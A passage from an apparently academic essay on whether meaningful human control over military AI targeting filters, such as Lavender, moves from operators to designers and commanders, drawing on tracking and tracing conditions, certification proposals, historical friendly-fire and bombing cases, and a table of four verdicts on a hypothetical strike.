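Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" here includes people as well as software. An operator can therefore repair the second half by rejecting the lorry with the pipes. In the earlier example, the filter passed 41% of lookalikes, and the operator's review cut the share wrongly approved to about 23%. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the required reliability depend on the purpose, but few people would accept 23% for an attack. The operator can't repair the first half at all.

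Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, and that a system can be under human control while it serves bad ends. In their example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is in control and to blame. When officers lowered Lavender's threshold because their superiors wanted more targets, the system was arguably responding to human reasons in the same way, namely those of people who ranked above the operators.

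Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. Someone who leaves an office thermostat at 72°F, forgetting that a colleague who needs a warmer room is about to visit, still controls the thermostat. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. On this view, an officer who sets a threshold without reading the test results controls the filter, but badly. If tracking is necessary for control, however, the filter may be under nobody's control.

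But Wood grants that the person firing into the air doesn't control exactly where the bullets land. Similarly, controlling a filter is different from controlling the attacks that result from it, and the claim that control relocates to the designers requires control of the attacks.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may justly blame them for those effects. This person need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver, for example, may be in no state to make decisions when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

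Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a story that helps the relocation claim. A captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice. A designer also sets up the operator's choice. But the captain knows who the prisoners are and could let them go at any moment, whereas an engineer who set a threshold last spring doesn't know who is on tonight's list and can't take anyone off it. Unlike Jim, operators can also refuse every candidate without making anything worse, at least in principle.

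Tracing can fail even when each group understands part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody is in control, because no one both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

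The Minab case looks very similar. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, while some military users reportedly expected its software to flag outdated records. An officer who lowers a threshold to fill that night's target list is more likely to meet the tracing condition, because the officer has some idea of the effect and reason to expect blame.

Even so, meeting both the tracking and tracing conditions doesn't establish that control has moved. The two conditions help determine whether an attack is under human control at all, and one suitably informed person anywhere in the chain is enough to satisfy tracing. Neither condition measures how much control each person has. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model for self-driving vehicles that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful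 control. A similar score for a targeting filter would require facts that armies mostly keep secret.

### Embedded judgement and certification

In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025), the legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues that human control "starts with the code". Trabucco treats control over an autonomous weapon as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and the layout of the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit where, when and against what it may operate. Operators guide it, watch it and call it off.

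Trabucco thinks that in some ways operators have the least control, because they get tired and machines may work too fast for them. The limits a commander sets can achieve more than a last-minute intervention.

This describes well who makes judgements that affect an attack, but calling every such judgement "control" comes close to making the relocation claim true by definition. A developer who labels a photograph as a rocket launcher has judged that photograph, not the lorry that the filter picks out two years later. The operator of a filter also has a power that the operator of an autonomous weapon may lack, since no attack goes ahead until someone approves the candidate. Trabucco concludes that control is distributed, which supports only the weak reading of the relocation claim.

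In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who helped to run the Tomahawk experiment, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly a red herring. Cummings would instead require two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove, by rigorous testing, that an autonomous weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances.

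The proposal draws on how air forces attack fixed targets. A team picks the target, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers, often weeks in advance. The pilot, who is under stress and has a heavy workload, mainly has to get the weapon to the right point in the sky. Cummings thinks human control over such an attack is probably most meaningful when the official gives final approval of the target.

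An army that wanted to certify a targeting filter would have to decide what to test. The filter might do worse than people on its own but better once an operator checks its candidates. It might also flag fewer false candidates than people do but miss more real targets. The result would hold only for the thresholds tested, so an officer who changed the threshold for one night would be using an uncertified system. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers didn't know how to predict when a computer-vision program would misidentify something, which makes any certificate hard to trust.

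Good certification would make attacks safer, but it wouldn't give the certifier control over them, just as inspecting a lift doesn't give the inspector control over where it stops.

People can also certify the wrong thing. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is quite clear. In the Minab case, it has not been clear so far, because Palantir and the officials give different accounts of what went wrong.

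Design and operations also depend on each other. Suppose engineers train a launcher detector on desert footage, and planners later use it over a city full of builders' lorries. The engineers may have built exactly what the army ordered, and the planners may have followed their procedures. The mistake is in pairing that detector with that city, and someone has to know about both the training data and the mission to notice it.

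### Deciding about types and deciding about cases

Suppose a pilot bombs a military compound through thick cloud. The pilot never sees the compound and relies on coordinates, a damage estimate and a legal check that other people prepared. Few would say this attack was out of human control, so control doesn't require a last look at the target. That helps the relocation claim, because people who did their work days earlier can then be in control.

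But those people examined that particular compound. A filter's designers have examined a type of object, never the specific lorry or house that an aircraft eventually hits. Deciding in general terms weakens the case for crediting them with control more than deciding early does. They also usually can't step in later.

But commanders also make general decisions. Wolf (2025) describes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* how armies may declare a whole group hostile, after which soldiers can attack any member they positively identify. The commander who makes the declaration hasn't considered the individual members, but surely has some control over whom the army attacks.

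Wolf divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages, from deciding who counts as a lawful target to locating a particular person. The stages in between include choosing a classification method and choosing the features that mark someone as a fighter. Wolf argues that precautions outside the operator's control are possible and sometimes legally necessary. So designers' decisions can matter legally without being decisions about a particular attack.

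Wood defends control by general rule at greater length, though he is writing about autonomous weapons. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. If a weapon hunts tanks by radar, sound and vibration but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, a commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving. Wood counts this as control, even if nobody can call the weapon back. If distance in space or time ruled out control, nobody could control an anti-tank mine or long-range artillery.

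Designers can also foresee roughly how many civilian objects a filter will wrongly list. In the earlier worked example, an engineer who has measured a false-alarm rate of 5% and knows that an area holds 9,900 civilian objects can expect about 495 of them to reach the list. If the objects pass or fail independently of each other, the standard deviation is √(9,900 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, so the true number would almost certainly lie between 430 and 560. Real errors come in clusters and battlefields differ from test data, so an actual forecast would be much rougher.

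Still, the engineer couldn't name any of the 495. Designers can have some control over a rate without having the control that operators can have over an individual case. A city that raises its speed limit may be able to estimate how many more people will die on its roads each year, and may deserve blame for the deaths, but it doesn't control any particular crash.

One of Abraham's sources said that officers treated Lavender's mistakes "statistically". *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024) also quotes this passage. It sounds as if the army managed the error rate and gave up on individual cases. Such evidence supports the relocation claim well if the claim is about the overall pattern of attacks, but much less if it is about individual attacks, which Article 36's standard concerns.

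### How review can weaken the designer's control

Wood accepts control by general rule, but he doesn't think it works the same way for decision-support systems. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has decided what to destroy and uses the weapon to do it, whereas an analyst who defers to a recommendation has handed over part of the decision, even though they still approve each strike. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

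Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets the parameters of a decision-support system, and then tells analysts to act on its recommendations, seems to be doing the same thing as the commander with the autonomous weapon. Wood replies that the commander has to think through the whole attack beforehand, including which bystanders may be present, because the weapon will soon be out of reach. With a decision-support system, people get involved only after the software has made its recommendation.

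If that is right, operator review can reduce mistakes but also weaken the designer's control, because an officer who expects someone to check every candidate target has less reason to think the attack through.

Wood's reply doesn't cover an officer who knows that operators will approve whatever appears and sets the area, classes and threshold with that in mind. This officer is in much the same position as the commander with the autonomous weapon. By Wood's own standard, control would then have moved to the officer, though not to a vendor who expected careful review.

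### When many people decide

In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the no-fly zone, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. Cummings reports that one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Many of those errors must have influenced the shooting, but it would be odd to say that everyone who made an error controlled the attack.

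A filter can involve even more people, but some philosophers and lawyers deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that the use of an autonomous weapon always follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. An essay on Lavender in Verfassungsblog (2024) also denies that such systems create a gap.

They may be right about responsibility. Several people can share the blame for one death, and a court can divide damages among them. But their separate decisions don't necessarily amount to control of the attack. If a vendor ships a default threshold, a data team defines "launcher" and a commander picks the area, none of them has decided to attack the lorry with the pipes.

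An army could reduce this problem by putting one officer in charge of all the settings, with access to the test results and the authority to switch the filter off. This would give one person most of what tracing requires, though not knowledge of each case. Trabucco similarly wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

### What human control is for

People want human control over weapons for several reasons, and a designer can satisfy some of them better than others.

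If the purpose of human control is safety, people should have control where it prevents the most harm, which has to be determined by testing. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, tightening the threshold prevented slightly more wrongful approvals than a more careful operator did, but it also hid more real targets. Safety in that example therefore depends slightly more on the designer. It would depend mostly on the operator if the filter's settings were already good and the operators were rushed.

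Moral responsibility requires someone with enough knowledge and freedom to deserve blame. Kozlovski discusses a manager called Herbert who turns down a job applicant on a biased program's recommendation. The program is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to trust it but can't see how it reaches its recommendations. Baum and colleagues, whom Kozlovski cites, argue that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination because he couldn't have known about it. An operator who sees only a score, and has an assurance from headquarters that the filter works, has a similar excuse unless they know the filter often makes mistakes.

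In Herbert's case, the people who accredited the program may deserve the blame if they should have found the bias, but they didn't choose which applicant to reject. It is therefore easier to attribute blame to designers than to attribute control to them.

Respect for the person attacked, by contrast, is a reason to deny that shaping a filter amounts to controlling an attack. Many people who object to killing by machine think that someone should consider a human being before killing them. A designer never considers the particular person attacked, and this would be true even if the filter made no mistakes. An operator could, but hardly by spending twenty seconds checking that a voice is male. For this purpose, the relocation claim is a complaint that nobody is doing the operator's job, which better engineering wouldn't fix.

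Human control can also give the public a say in targeting. People on a target list can't contest their scores, but voters could demand that their government publish how its filters define a fighter. That would increase voters' influence over designers more than over operators. Some institutions may also want a human in the process mainly to reassure people, which an operator's signature can do even if the operator has read nothing.

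### Four verdicts on one strike

Suppose a filter flags vehicles as possible rocket launchers at a threshold score of 0.80, and a lorry scores 0.86. An operator approves the strike, and a missile kills the driver, who was delivering pipes. The table lists facts that would favour each of four verdicts about who controlled the strike.

| | Control stays with the operator | Control moves to a designer | Control is shared | Control is lost |
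|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the settings | The operator can, and knows what the change will do | An officer set them for that road and that night; the operator can't change them | The operator can get the officer to change them | The vendor's default is in use, and nobody has reviewed it |
| Seeing excluded material | The operator can search it | Only the officer can | The operator gets regular samples | Nobody looks at it |
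| Consulting an independent source | The operator has one and the time to use it | The officer has one but tells operators not to wait for it | The operator can request one through the officer | None is available, or each side thinks the other has checked |
| Foreseeing the mistake | The operator can see that the load is unclear | The officer knows that pipes fool the filter and that operators will approve the lorry | The officer knows the filter's weaknesses and tells the operator | The vendor knows about pipes, but the officer and operator don't |
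| Stopping the strike | The operator is free to refuse | The officer can call it off, and operators have orders to approve | Either can stop it | The operator could refuse but has no grounds to |

Not all the facts in a column need to be present. For the driver's death, the independent source probably matters most. A scout with a view of the road could have reported pipes, whatever the threshold was. An operator with such a source and the time to use it had a good deal of control over this strike, even without access to the settings or the excluded material. Someone who met all of Sharkey's conditions would be in a similar position.

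Operators' access to the material a filter excludes matters more if the complaint is about the choice of target, as when the filter discards a launcher that the army could have hit with less danger to civilians. The operator then still controls the approval but not which alternatives are available.

Control moved only if someone other than the operator had it, so showing that the operator lacked it is not enough. An officer who changes settings during an operation may have control, as with Lavender's lowered threshold, if that account is true. A vendor would rarely have control unless its staff were adjusting the filter during the operation and could see the results.

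An operator's screen can look the same whether nobody controls the attack or control has moved to whoever set the filter. In both cases, a hurried person approves a target with a score of 0.86. An investigator would need other evidence to distinguish the two, starting with who last changed the threshold, what they knew about its effects, and whether they could have cancelled the attack.

Shared control is the most natural conclusion for a well-run system, but it's also the easiest to claim without evidence. An army that says everyone from the engineer to the operator shares control should be able to show what each of them can change. If an operator asks for a different threshold and waits six months for an answer, the operator has little control over the filter.

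To give operators more control, designers could let them change the settings themselves, and some software already lets users write their own alert rules. But operators also need to know what a change will do. An operator who has never seen a test result can influence the list by lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, but has little control over it.
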